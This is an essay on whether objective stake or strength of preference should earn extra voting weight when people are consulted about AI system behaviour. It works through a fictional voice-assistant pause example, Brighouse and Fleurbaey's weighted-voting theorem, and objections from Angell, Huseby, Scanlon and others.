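# Objective Stake or Strength of Preference: Which Should Earn Extra Voice over AI Behavior

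## What a stake is, what preference intensity is, and how they come apart

Companies that build AI systems decide how those systems behave, such as which requests a chatbot turns down, how long a voice assistant waits for an answer, and what tone it uses with a stranger. Some people have more to gain or lose from such a rule than others, and some care more about it, but these need not be the same people. Political theorists have argued for decades over whether having more at stake or caring more should give a person more than an equal say. The same question now arises when an AI developer consults users or the public about a rule and has to decide whether to count everyone's answer equally.

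A person's *interests* are whatever makes her life go better or worse. Her *stake* in a decision is how much the options differ in their effect on her interests, regardless of how she feels about the decision. Her *preference intensity* is how strongly she wants one option rather than another. A patient can have a large stake in a change to her hospital's software and no opinion about it.

This notion of stake follows *Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey, 2010), which argues that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. The paper defines interests broadly, as human flourishing rather than money, and explicitly denies that feeling strongly about an issue is enough to earn more power. On this account, a stake always concerns a pair of options. Someone may have a large stake in A against B and almost none in B against C, and calling their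 stake in all three "medium" would misstate both. The size of a stake also doesn't show which option a person favors. An official may know roughly how much a ruling matters to deaf users without knowing which outcome they want, so people still need to vote.

*Extra voice* is more influence on a decision than an equal share. It can be more votes, a heavier vote, a veto, or a larger place in the sample of people the organisers consult. A *voting weight* is the number by which the organisers multiply a person's vote before adding up the votes. In small groups, influence may not be proportional to weight. If one voter has a weight of 1 and three others have a weight of 2 each, the first voter can never change the result, because any two of the others already make a majority.

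Excluding someone gives her a weight of zero, so we have to decide who votes before deciding how much each vote counts. One well-known answer, the all-affected principle, is that a person should have a say in a decision if and only if it affects her interests. The principle alone doesn't settle how much weight her say should have. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, list other things that any full version has to settle: whether the principle covers firms and families or only states, which interests count, and whether a decision must actually affect a person, probably affect her, or only possibly do so. For a product used worldwide, the choice between actual, probable and possible effects greatly affects the size of the electorate.

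### A voice assistant and a pause

Suppose engineers must choose how long a voice assistant waits after a speaker goes silent before it replies. A short wait makes replies quick but cuts off many people who stammer, whose speech often stops briefly mid-sentence. A longer wait lets them finish but slightly delays replies to everyone else.

A hundred people use the assistant. The numbers below are fictional. The "level" columns show how well each person's interests fare under each option, on the same scale for everyone. The last column shows how strongly each person would say she wants her preferred option.

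| Group | People | Level, short pause | Level, long pause | Stake of each | Prefers | Reported intensity of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who stammer | 10 | 4 | 9 | 5 | long | 3 |
| Impatient users | 20 | 25 | 24.5 | 0.5 | short | 4 |
| Remaining users | 70 | 25 | 24.5 | 0.5 | short | 0.2 |

Three ways of counting give these totals:

| Basis of the count | For the short pause | For the long pause | Winner |
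|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 90 | 10 | short |
| Votes weighted by stake | 90 × 0.5 = 45 | 10 × 5 = 50 | long |
| Votes weighted by intensity | 20 × 4 + 70 × 0.2 = 94 | 10 × 3 = 30 | short |

The stake count is close. With 101 fluent speakers instead of ninety, the short pause would win 50.5 to 50, even though each person who stammers would still have ten times as much at stake as anyone else. Weighting by stake protects a minority only so far as its losses are larger, in sum, than the small gains on the other side. (Only the gap between the two levels enters a stake. That the ten start from a far lower level adds nothing, unless one also gives priority to the worse off, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey do in the theorem with which they support weighted majority voting.)

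The twenty impatient users decide the intensity count. Without them, the long pause wins, 30 to 14. They make up a fifth of the population and each has half a point to lose, but their annoyance at waiting outweighs everything else in the sum.

Abstention does not help either. Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that under equal votes a minority with high stakes can win if enough of a low-stakes majority stays at home, so turnout has roughly the same effect as weighting votes. Here the seventy nearly indifferent users might well abstain, and the vote would then go 20 to 10 for the short pause. Turnout depends on how much people care, so it reflects stake only where people with more at stake also care more.

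### Three things called intensity

The 3 or 4 in the table is an answer to a question, and writers on the subject have used "intensity" to mean at least three different things that such an answer might express.

Preference intensity is how strongly a person feels about an outcome. *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) opens with two couples deciding how to spend the evening after dinner. Three of the four have only mild preferences among bridge, a film, chamber music and talk. The fourth, Mr. Smith, is tired, has listened to chamber music all afternoon while working, and cares enormously that they simply sit and chat. Face to face, everybody can see this. Opinion polls try to measure intensity by asking whether a person agrees strongly or mildly, but Kendall and Carey think it highly doubtful that such questions measure it in terms that mean anything to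 a political system. People also have no common unit for "strongly", so a rating of 4 from one user may express the same strength of feeling as a 2 from another.

Preference intensity can also mean how much a person would give up to get her way. The political scientist Seth Hill bases a theory of elections on this meaning in *Frustrated Majorities* (2022). In his theory, candidates learn how much voters care from the burdens they will take on, such as writing emails, making personal contact or giving money. This provides a rough unit of intensity. In their review of the book, Goidel, Davis and Gåddie (2023) ask whether a campaign contribution is the same sacrifice as an email, and what to conclude about people who cannot make the sacrifice at all. The same problem would arise in the running example if the assistant's maker judged intensity by who rings the helpline to complain, because it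 would hear little from people who find telephone calls an ordeal.

People can also make sacrifices for things they don't want. Kendall and Carey imagine a man holding his month's pay who wants above all to disappear and start again, but goes home to a miserable household out of duty. An observer who infers his preferences from his conduct will conclude that he wanted to go home.

The last meaning is importance on reflection, or how much something matters to a person when she considers it calmly. Angell and Huseby use the word this way when they say that how much a decision affects someone depends on how many of her interests it touches, how far it touches them, and the "intensity" with which she holds them, by which they mean their importance to her. A recovering drinker may want a drink one night more than she wants anything else and still say, truthfully, that staying sober is the most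 important thing in her life. An interest that is important to her in this sense makes her stake larger, even if she feels nothing in particular on the day of the vote.

Preference intensity, in its plain sense, means felt strength, and sacrifice is a way of measuring it from outside. Importance on reflection is closer to stake. A survey that asks "how important is this to you?" may pick up any of the three. Salience, how prominent an issue is relative to others, is a separate concept. Goidel and colleagues object that Hill blurs salience with intensity. A voter can feel strongly about abortion and still vote based on the economy.

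### What interests are

Whether a stake can differ from a preference depends on what makes a life go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard division into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. Two versions of desire theory matter here, one based on the wants people actually have and the other on the wants they would have if they knew more.

*Pleasant experience.* For hedonists, well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of English utilitarianism, measured an experience mainly by its duration and intensity. By intensity he meant how strong the pleasure is while it lasts, not how strongly someone wants it. People often crave things that turn out to give them little pleasure, so stake and preference intensity can differ widely. On this view, the stake of a person who stammers is the hours of frustration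 she goes through, however resigned she is to them.

On the satisfied-wants view, a life goes better as more of what the person wants comes about, whether or not she notices. If the wants that count are her wants about the decision itself, each in proportion to its strength, then stake and intensity are the same quantity. The running example would then be impossible, because the ten report 3 and the twenty report 4, so the ten could not have ten times the stake. Most desire theorists would say that the deeper want behind the opinion counts instead, such as the want to be heard out. Stake and intensity can then differ, because people can be wrong about which option serves that want.

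On the informed-wants view, a person's good is what she would want if she had the facts and reasoned well. Her stake differs from the present intensity of her preference only as far as information would change her mind. It still depends on her own outlook. An overview on PhilPapers, a database of philosophical writing, classes such theories as subjective because they make a thing good for someone only if she has a favourable attitude to it, or would have one under idealized conditions.

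*Objective goods.* On the remaining view, some things, such as health, friendship or knowledge, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. There is then no limit to how far her stake in a decision can differ from the strength of her preference, so someone indifferent to a decision may have more at stake in it than anyone else.

So the choice of theory also affects who can say how large a stake is. If a person's stake depends on what she wants now, she is the obvious person to ask. The less a theory relies on her present wants, the more plausible it is that an outsider's estimate could be right where hers is wrong. But the outsider is also more open to the charge of paternalism, which is replacing a competent person's judgment of her own good with one's own.

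The literature on aligning AI systems with human values makes much the same distinction. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguished six things that an AI agent might track: a person's instructions, her expressed intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if rational and informed, her interests, and moral values. He gave three reasons why revealed preferences are a poor guide to what is good for people or fair to others. First, people want things that harm them, for example through ignorance or addiction. Second, they have preferences about how other people should behave, some of them malicious. Third, people who have had little may come to want little as a result. Full information and sound reasoning would solve only some of these problems, since a well-informed person can still want to harm herself.

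Gabriel was quite sympathetic to interests as a target, and thought people disagree less about well-being than philosophers' disputes suggest. But he mainly considered one person and one agent. When several people's interests conflict, he wrote, an account based on interests also needs a way to manage the trade-offs. Weighting votes by stake is one candidate, and weighting them by preference would be a rival.

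### Dahl's intensity problem

The conflict between stake and strength of preference predates AI. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked how majority rule should apply when just over half of people slightly prefer one policy and just under half very strongly prefer another. He thought that even someone who finds the rule reasonable when both sides care equally might find it intolerable in this case. In a passage that Kendall and Carey quote, he added that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation".

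Henry Mayo made a similar concession in a 1960 textbook. He imagined half the people plus one, all lukewarm, overruling half minus one, all passionate, and granted that in such artificial terms this would offend common sense and fair play. He added that the situation would not arise, except perhaps with permanent or alienated minorities. Kendall and Carey thought that Mayo offered no justification beyond that remark, and that Dahl gave no ethical reason for departing from majority rule, only an appeal to stability. They thought that a system that ignores intensity loses people's cooperation, but denied that intense preferences should win just because they are intense.

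According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Dahl*, which carry a warning about their accuracy, Dahl concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule can solve the problem, including judicial review and equal representation of the states in the Senate. Hill is more optimistic. He argues that ordinary elections sometimes deliver what an intense minority wants without any special rule, because candidates are surer of winning the votes of people who care intensely. In his model, this leaves voters better off in the utilitarian sense. While his reviewers accept the logic, they doubt the premises, above all the assumption that candidates know which side voters are on but not how much they care.

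All of this concerns intensity, though the examples tend to hide that. Mr. Smith cares enormously and is also exhausted, so giving weight to stake or to intensity would lead to the same evening. If he were instead leaving in five minutes and could not bear the thought of the others playing bridge without him, he would care just as much but have almost nothing at stake. If Mrs. Jones had a migraine and a horror of making a fuss, she would have a lot at stake but show only a weak preference. Stake and intensity also differ in the voice assistant case. The users with the most intense preferences are in the majority, so a procedure that solved Dahl's problem perfectly would still choose the short pause.

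The four possible combinations, with an imaginary AI case for each:

| | High intensity | Low intensity |
|---|---|---|
| **High stake** | A blind man relies on an assistant to describe photographs and campaigns against a rule that would stop it from describing faces. | A woman applies for housing, and an AI model ranks her application. She does not know that the model exists. |
| **Low stake** | A man is outraged that a chatbot writes horror stories for other adults. He never reads them. | A user half notices whether her assistant spells "colour" with a *u*. |

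Equal votes give all four people the same voice. Weighting by stake or by intensity would give the blind man more voice and leave the last user with little, so the choice between stake and intensity matters for the other two. Their classification is open to argument. Someone who thinks a life goes well when a person's wants are satisfied could reply that the man who hates horror stories does have a large stake, because the world is not as he badly wants it to be. That reply fails only if wants about other people's reading don't count towards how well his own life goes. One letter explaining how the ranking works might give the woman a very intense preference. Information would affect the ten people who stammer less, because they already know that the assistant cuts them off, and their answer is 3.

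## Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proposal: votes weighted by objective stake

Of the three ways of counting votes on the pause, only weighting by stake gave the ten people who stammer the longer wait. It follows the proportionality principle of the philosopher Brighouse and the economist Fleurbaey, which states that "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." By power they mean institutional influence over the result, such as votes, a veto or a right to leave. Strong feeling alone earns no extra power, but feelings can count indirectly, because someone whom a decision would make miserable for months stands to lose some flourishing, whatever the decision is about.

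They propose replacing equal power with this principle in democratic theory, and they think it also describes existing practice better. Citizens have roughly comparable stakes in a general election, so they get equal votes. People who live elsewhere have little at stake in a town's local affairs, so the town decides alone. Only the individual has a stake in her own thoughts, so nobody else gets a say in them. They thus derive basic liberties from the same principle as voting rights. They also point out that every election so far has used unequal weights, because outsiders have always had a weight of zero.

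One of Brighouse and Fleurbaey's examples, shareholders who vote in proportion to their shares, fits their definition of stake badly. A pensioner whose few shares are her life's savings may have more flourishing at risk than a fund that owns a tenth of the company, yet she gets almost no votes.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey give no extra votes for expertise. They reject the philosopher John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people several votes, because knowing more about an issue does not give anyone the right to represent other people's interests. An engineer who understands speech recognition may persuade other voters with good reasons, but her voting weight depends only on her own stake. They apply the principle to firms, families and religious groups as well as states, so it plausibly covers a company's rule about a voice assistant. Users can also put pressure on the company by switching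 to a rival product. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this as legitimate in a well-functioning market, though they think people often overestimate how easy it is to leave.

### Respect, autonomy and results

Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not treat the principle as self-evident. They support it with three arguments, based on respect, autonomy and good outcomes.

The usual argument for "one person, one vote" is that institutions owe everyone equal respect and must therefore give everyone equal power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think this argument implicitly assumes equal stakes. When stakes are blatantly unequal, they say, equal votes are disrespectful because they subject people with a lot to lose to "the will of the unconcerned or the less concerned". They add that it matters how much respect people are shown, as well as whether they are shown it equally. A government that settles every village's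 local affairs by a national vote treats all villagers equally but shows each of them little respect.

One worry is that unequal votes mark some people as inferior. Brighouse and Fleurbaey refuse to weight ordinary adults' votes by moral competence, partly because a publicly acknowledged low status would hurt. A low stake is less insulting, since it changes from one decision to the next and implies nothing about a person's abilities. Bengtson, in *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism*, argues that people can live together as equals under unequal voting weights if their stakes differ. There is a little evidence about how people view such schemes. Berndt Rasmussen's doctoral thesis on weighted majority voting, *Democracy and the Common Good* (2013), reports an experiment by Dimdins and colleagues in which participants ranked voting schemes for an imaginary city deciding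 on a construction site. They preferred schemes that gave more votes to residents with more at stake, measured by distance from the site or by the change in the value of their homes. But the participants were judging as outsiders whose own votes had not been reduced.

The respect argument is also ambiguous, because "unconcerned" can mean that a decision does not affect someone or that she does not care about it. A defender of preference intensity could use the same sentence to complain that equal votes subject passionate people to indifferent ones. The argument counts against equal votes, but it supports stake over intensity only if one already holds that respect is owed to people's interests more than to their feelings.

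The argument from autonomy separates stake from intensity better. A person has more control over her life if she alone decides what concerns only her. Likewise, Brighouse and Fleurbaey say, people control their lives better if they have more power over shared decisions in which they have more at stake. Equal power over everything might make everyone equally autonomous, but only to a low degree, because each person would live under the rule of the whole group. Suppose a man never reads horror stories but is outraged that a chatbot writes them for other adults. Weighting by intensity would give him a large say in what other people read, which a concern for autonomy should prevent. Weighting by stake gives him little or none, provided that his wants about other people's reading do not count as interests of his own.

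The argument is weakest where it extends from private to shared decisions. Sole authority over a private matter gives a person control of it. Under stake weighting, each of the ten people who stammer holds 5 of the 95 units of voting weight instead of 1 vote in 100, so each has a better chance of getting her way but is still far from controlling the decision. Proportional weights improve autonomy to some degree, and how much depends on whether the measure of stake captures what the person herself considers important in her life.

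The last argument is that weighted votes lead to better decisions. For this Brighouse and Fleurbaey have a theorem.

### The theorem and its proof

Iᵢ(x) is how well person i's interests fare under option x. These are the "levels" in the table for the running example. The theorem uses a *prioritarian* standard, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This standard applies a concave function f, one that rises more and more slowly, to each level. If f is the square root, for example, raising a level from 4 to 9 increases its square root by 1, while raising it from 100 to 105 increases its square root by only about a quarter.

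For every pair of options x and y, give person i the voting weight

|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

and suppose that everyone votes for the option that is better for her own interests. The theorem says that weighted majority voting will then rank the options by the sum of f(Iᵢ) over all the people.

The proof takes a few lines. Subtract the weight of the votes for y from the weight of the votes for x. Anyone who does better under x votes for x, and so adds f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y)) to this margin. Anyone who does better under y votes for y, and so takes f(Iᵢ(y)) − f(Iᵢ(x)) away from it. Taking that away is the same as adding f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y)). Both kinds of voter therefore contribute the same expression, and

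margin of x over y = Σ f(Iᵢ(x)) − Σ f(Iᵢ(y)).

The margin is positive exactly when x has the larger sum, so x wins exactly when it is better by the prioritarian standard. (Brighouse and Fleurbaey require only that f be concave, but the proof also needs f to rise with I. Otherwise a person who voted for her interests could be voting for the option with the lower f.)

With f as the square root, the pause vote comes out like this:

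| Group | People | √ level, short pause | √ level, long pause | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who stammer | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 for the long pause |
| Everyone else | 90 | 5 | 4.95 | 0.05 | about 4.5 for the short pause |

The long pause wins by 10 to about 4.5. Without f, it won by only 50 to 45 on raw stakes. The square root helps the ten because their interests fare much worse to begin with. It also raises the number of fluent speakers they can outvote from 99 to 198.

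### Why the votes cannot go in a circle

Majority voting with equal votes can fail to produce a winner. Berndt Rasmussen describes three people choosing between cooking at home, going to a restaurant and ordering in, and uses numbers to represent how good each option is for each person.

| Option | First person | Second person | Third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook at home | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
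| Restaurant | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Order in | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If each person has one vote, cooking beats the restaurant by two to one, the restaurant beats ordering in by two to one, and ordering in beats cooking by two to one. Whatever the group picks, a majority prefers another option. If votes are weighted by stake and f leaves the numbers unchanged, cooking and the restaurant tie at 2 to 2, and ordering in beats each of them by 3 to 2.

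This always happens, because the margin between two options is the difference between their totals. If x has a higher total than y, and y has a higher total than z, then x has a higher total than z. Equal votes produce no such totals, and a different majority can win each contest, including some people who hardly care about the result.

Weighted votes also prevent a less familiar failure, in which equal votes on several questions leave everyone worse off. Suppose a pub asks its customers which sport to show, whether to charge for entry and whether to allow smoking. In Berndt Rasmussen's version, each third of the customers cares greatly about a different question and slightly opposes what the other thirds want on theirs. Say that a customer gains 5 if she gets her way on the question she cares about most and 1 for each of the others. With equal votes, each third loses its most important question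 by two to one, and everyone gains 2. With votes weighted by stake, each third wins that question, because 5 outweighs 1 + 1, and everyone gains 5.

Each pair of options needs its own set of weights, so three options require three sets and ten options require 45. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that this may be tedious and recommend the principle as a guide, without insisting on exact proportions. A simpler method is to give each person one weight for the whole election, but *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) shows why that weight is hard to define. If one voter values three options at 1, 1 and 0, and another values them at 1, 0 and 0, it isn't clear which of them has more at stake overall. Comparing the options in pairs avoids this problem, because the voters have equal stakes in the first option against the third, only the second voter has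 a stake in the first against the second, and only the first voter has a stake in the second against the third.

Flanigan and colleagues also calculate how much benefit can be lost when each voter has a single weight. They take the ratio of the best option's total benefit to the winner's, in the worst possible case. If a rule uses only people's rankings and always picks a definite winner, this ratio has no upper limit. If people vote for their favourite and each vote has a weight based on the gap between the voter's best and worst options, the ratio is at most the number of options. With five options, the winner could deliver as little as a fifth of the best option's benefit, but no less.

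### When people don't vote for their own interests

The theorem assumes that people vote for what is better for them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey expect that some will vote for the common good instead, and think this is harmless. Berndt Rasmussen proves that it is harmless in votes between two options. If everyone votes for her own interests, the better option wins. If one person then switches to voting for the common good, either she was already voting for the better option and nothing changes, or she moves her votes to it and it wins by more. The same holds for each further person who switches.

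But other kinds of unselfishness can tip the result towards the worse option, especially when the voter's weight is large. She might vote for the good of everyone except herself, or only for the good of her family. In the running example, the ten people who stammer might vote for the short pause out of politeness. The short pause would then win unanimously, although the long pause is better by the theorem's standard.

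People can also trade votes across decisions. Berndt Rasmussen imagines three friends who are deciding where to eat and which film to watch:

| Person | Eating | Film |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 for the restaurant | 5 for the comedy |
| Second | 5 for staying in | 1 for the comedy |
| Third | 1 for the restaurant | 5 for the horror film |

If all three friends vote for what they prefer, the restaurant and the comedy both win by 6 to 5. But the second and third friends can agree to trade their small votes. Staying in and the horror film then win by 6 to 5, and those two friends get 5 each instead of 1, while the first gets nothing instead of 10. The total falls from 12 to 10. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that, once the weights are fixed, weighted voting is no easier to manipulate than ordinary majority voting. That is true of a single choice between two options, where no one gains by voting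 against her preference, but it doesn't rule out bargains over several decisions.

### The theorem with felt intensity in place of interests

The proof does not depend on I measuring interests. If we replace Iᵢ(x) with gᵢ(x), the strength of person i's feeling in favour of x, weight each vote by |gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(y)|, and assume people vote for the option they feel more strongly in favour of, the same proof shows that the winner is the option with the larger sum of felt intensity. In the running example this is the intensity count, which the short pause won by 94 to 30, and the theorem correctly implies that the short pause has the higher total of felt intensity.

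Berndt Rasmussen generalizes the result into a "generic theorem", in which one first chooses a standard for what is best for the group and then defines stakes to match it. The weighted vote will satisfy many such standards. Suppose the only goal is to get as many people as possible above some minimum level of well-being. Each person the decision would move across that line then has a stake of one, and everyone else has a stake of zero. If the line is at 5, the long pause wins by 10 to 0. If the line is at 24.75, only the ninety fluent speakers cross it, and the short pause wins by 90 to 0.

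Weighted votes can maximize either flourishing or felt intensity, depending on which goal we have already chosen. So the argument from good results does not show that stake is a better basis for the weights than intensity. Anyone who does not equate a person's good with the satisfaction of her present wants has to defend flourishing as the goal on other grounds.

Immunity to cycles is not a reason to prefer stake over intensity either, but it restricts how surveys can measure intensity. The proof requires each person's weights to come from one number per option, so that the gap from A to C is the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. A survey that asks people to rate the strength of their preference on each pair from 1 to 5 doesn't guarantee this. Someone who answers 3 for A over B and 3 for B over C would have to answer 6 for A over C, but the scale stops at 5, so cycles can return.

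### Why hold a vote if the stakes are known

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that even if officials could measure everyone's stake, they would still need a vote, because a stake gives the size of a person's interest in a decision but not which option it favors. They call this size the "intensity" of the interest, meaning how much is at stake, not how strongly anyone feels. Officials could set the weights in advance and learn from the votes which option each person's interest favors.

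According to Berndt Rasmussen, officials choosing the best option themselves would need to know which option is better for each person, how large the difference is, and how it compares with other people's differences. To set raw weights, they need only the last two. Prioritarian weights require somewhat more, because they also depend on how well off each person is.

The reply works only where officials don't know which option is better for the people affected. In the running example they do know, because anyone who knows that people who stammer would lose 5 points under one option can tell which option it is. That vote would be almost a formality, though it might correct a mistake about some individuals, such as a person who stammers but wants quick replies.

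Estimates don't need to be very accurate if stakes differ greatly. Flanigan and colleagues describe a referendum on taller buildings in which 10 percent of residents are renters who risk losing their homes and 90 percent are homeowners who might lose a little property value. They give each renter 100 points for approval and each homeowner 1 point for rejection. With equal votes, the plan fails, although approving it would bring more than ten times the benefit of rejecting it. The result changes if each renter's vote counts for a little over 9 times a homeowner's, so officials could underestimate the renters' stake by a factor of ten and still reach the right decision. Flanigan and colleagues also prove that their guarantee weakens only in proportion to the errors in estimated stakes. In the pause example, by contrast, the raw stakes of 50 and 45 are so close that underestimating the larger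 one by just over a tenth reverses the decision.

Fleurbaey and Lojkine (2025), in *Optimal enfranchisement*, study when it is best to use a still cruder method, giving some people a vote and others none. They find that if no one's opinion is more predictable in advance than anyone else's, it is optimal to let only the people with the highest stakes vote, and to make this group smaller the more concentrated the stakes are. But if everyone independently favours "yes" with the same probability, and that probability is not one half, adding voters has a separate benefit because it makes the right decision more likely. The pause vote meets neither condition, because a user's speech predicts how she will vote.

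### Stakes defined by a theory of justice

To calculate a weight, someone has to decide what counts as flourishing and how much priority the worse off should have. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think a general theory of social justice should settle both. They argue that the principle will sometimes work against justice if stakes are defined independently of it. They favour a liberal egalitarian theory, in which each person is master of her own life, but say the principle is compatible with many others. They add that many theories of justice make a person's interests depend substantially on her own view of what is important or best for her, which limits how far an official's measure of her stake can differ from her own.

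Under this proposal, poor people may get more votes than rich people. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that this sounds odd, but they point out that old electoral systems gave votes only to property owners, partly on the theory that only taxpayers had a stake in political decisions. Their proposal would also tie votes to wealth, but in the opposite direction. In an egalitarian society there would be no poor people, and power over basic political questions would be roughly equal. Brighouse and Fleurbaey leave open whether extra votes for the poor would be a good remedy in societies as unequal as today's.

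### Angell and Huseby's objections

Angell and Huseby also want votes to be weighted by how much a decision affects each person, but they reject the link to social justice. Their first objection is that this link may produce unjust outcomes. They imagine a badly off man who sincerely believes in a mistaken ideal of justice. His disadvantage gives his vote extra weight, which helps elect a president who shares his ideal. Her policies make him worse off, so his vote has even more weight at the next election and helps her win again. His vote could gain weight this way under the square root, where losing one point has a weight of about 0.13 for someone at 16 and about 0.27 for someone at 4.

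This questions whether the theorem, which assumes that people vote for their interests, applies to real voters, but it does not refute the theorem. Brighouse and Fleurbaey recognised the problem and hoped that well-run public deliberation would correct false beliefs about the effects of policies. Berndt Rasmussen replies more formally, showing that in large electorates, under certain further conditions, weighted voting is nearly certain to pick the best option even if voters are on average only somewhat better than chance at judging what is good for them or for everyone. But such results generally require voters' mistakes to be largely independent, and a mistaken ideology spreads from person to person. The loop that Angell and Huseby describe is therefore a danger where many badly off people make the same mistake. Equal votes also let that mistake do harm, but they do not give the people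 who make it more votes each time.

Angell and Huseby also object that the scheme imposes one theory of justice on people who disagree about justice. In a democracy, they argue, citizens should settle such disagreements together. Building one theory into the voting weights denies everyone a part in that decision, including people who agree with the theory. If everyone did agree about justice, there would be little left to vote on.

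The choice of f can change the result. Suppose 150 fluent speakers use the voice assistant, along with the ten people who stammer. With raw stakes the short pause wins, 75 to 50. With the square root the long pause wins, 10 to about 7.5. Everyone's interests and votes are the same in both counts. The only difference is how much priority the worse off receive, which the voters did not choose.

Berndt Rasmussen gives the best reply, which is that every distribution of votes is open to the same complaint. In 2006 the City of Stockholm held a referendum on a congestion tax, and about 53 percent voted yes. Many people who regularly drove in from the surrounding area thought they should have had a vote too. Fourteen neighbouring municipalities held their own referendums, and when city and county votes were combined, about 52.5 percent were against. Giving each voter in the city one vote and everyone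 outside it none was also a judgment about whose interests mattered, and it decided which side had the majority. Still, equal votes require much less judgment than prioritarian weights. Someone has to decide who gets a vote, but nobody has to say what makes a life go well or how much more a loss matters to a poor person than to a rich one. Holding a vote on f would only raise the question of how to weight those votes.

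Their last objection is that the scheme ignores how much a decision affects people who are well off. Suppose A is as well off as justice requires, and her life plans depend crucially on a decision. B is slightly worse off than justice requires, and the decision barely affects him. Angell and Huseby say that B has the larger stake on Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view, which seems plainly wrong. To check this with the formula, suppose the decision lowers A's level from 100 to 50 and B's from 16 to 15.

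| Function f | A's weight | B's weight | Who has more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (no priority for the worse off) | 50 | 1 | A, 50 times as much |
| √x | 2.93 | 0.13 | A, about 23 times as much |
| −1/x | 0.0100 | 0.0042 | A, about 2.4 times as much |
| −1/x² | 0.00030 | 0.00054 | B, about 1.8 times as much |

A has more weight under the square root, and even under the much steeper −1/x. B has more weight only if the priority for the worse off is very strong, as with −1/x², and someone who accepts that much priority already accepts that small losses to badly off people can matter more than large losses to well-off people. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow any finite degree of priority, so their view permits giving B more weight but does not require it.

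Angell and Huseby reach a different answer because they take a person's stake to be the distance between her present level and the level that justice entitles her to. A then has no stake, since she already has her just share. The formula instead compares the person's level under one option with her level under the other, and justice enters only through the way levels are measured and the shape of f. Angell and Huseby's second example fails for the same reason. They suppose that A and B are equally well off from the point of view of justice and have equal stakes, even though a decision affects A hugely and B barely. But if both start at 100 and A falls to 50 while B falls to 99, A has more weight under every f that rises with well-being.

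A narrower version of the objection still holds. Under any strictly concave f, a well-off person has less weight than a badly off person who stands to lose the same amount. Suppose a wealthy woman who stammers would fall from 100 to 95 if the assistant kept cutting her off. She would have about a quarter of the weight of someone who would fall from 9 to 4. Angell and Huseby hold that how much a decision affects someone is separate from how well off she is, and that only the first should determine her vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey can avoid the discount by using raw levels instead of a concave function, but they would then give up the priority for the worse off that their theory of justice was supposed to provide.

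## Counting what matters to the person: Scanlon's monument and Angell and Huseby's voting weights

Brighouse and Fleurbaey leave the measure of a stake to a theory of justice, and they expect many such theories to make a person's interests depend on her own view of what is important. But that view may be unusual. In *Preference and urgency*, T. M. Scanlon (1975) imagines a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denies that this makes the man's claim on strangers for help with the monument as strong as a claim for help in getting enough to eat, even if both would require the same sacrifice from the strangers.

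Scanlon observes that almost every theory of right and wrong needs a standard for comparing how an action affects different people. He calls a standard subjective if it rests only on the preferences of the people concerned, and objective otherwise. On a subjective standard, the strength of the builder's claims depends on his own ranking, so his claim to help with the monument is stronger than his claim to food. Scanlon thinks this clashes badly with our intuitions, and that in practice we seem to use an objective standard.

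The main reason for an objective standard is that the builder is asking something of people who don't share his god. He can explain a claim to food in terms they already accept, because they need to eat too, but he can explain his claim to a monument only by saying how much he wants it or by converting them. If wanting something badly were enough, people could increase their claims on everyone else by wanting things more, and people with modest wants would lose out. A standard that people with very different aims could all accept would instead start from what nearly everyone needs.

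Scanlon wrote that the reasons for using an objective standard seem inconclusive and possibly circular. We may say that the claim to food is stronger because food is more urgent, then find that by "more urgent" we only mean that claims to it are stronger. It is also unclear how low a monument ranks in urgency. G. A. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, points out that Scanlon gives religious concerns a special urgency later in the same paper, so the monument must count as less urgent than a decent diet, but not as trivial. Scanlon also allows that the builder may have some claim to help.

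A defender of preference satisfaction can reply that if the builder would rather have fifty pounds' worth of stone than fifty pounds' worth of food, giving him the stone would cost the town no more and leave him better off by his own account. This is a good reason to let him choose the form of the help, but it doesn't show how much help the town owes him. If he earns enough to eat well and is hungry only because he spends his food money on stone, he has little claim to more under an objective standard, although under a standard based on preference he would count as someone in desperate need.

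Extra voting weight takes something from other people, even though a vote is not a request for help. If ten people have one vote each, each holds 10 percent of the voting power. If one of them gets a weight of five because the question matters so much to him, he holds 5 of 14 units, and each other person's share falls to about 7 percent. The other nine may fairly ask him to justify this, just as strangers may ask the monument builder why they should help him.

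### Expensive tastes

The same problem arises when people divide money. Cohen quotes the political philosopher John Rawls, who imagines one person satisfied with milk, bread and beans and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. To make them equally satisfied, we would have to give the wine lover more money. Rawls thought people help form their own preferences, so others may leave them to pay for the expensive ones.

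Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, describes a wealthy man with several children, one of whom is blind and another a playboy with expensive tastes. If he wants his children to be equal in welfare, he must leave extra money to the blind child, because blindness makes life more costly, and to the playboy, because his pleasures cost more. If he wants them to be equal in resources, the playboy gets nothing extra for his tastes. The blind child can still get more, since Dworkin treats a disability as a shortage of resources.

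Counting only satisfaction puts a disability and a taste on the same scale. After a change to an AI assistant, a blind user who can no longer find out what is in a photograph may report the same distress as a user who dislikes the new tone of voice.

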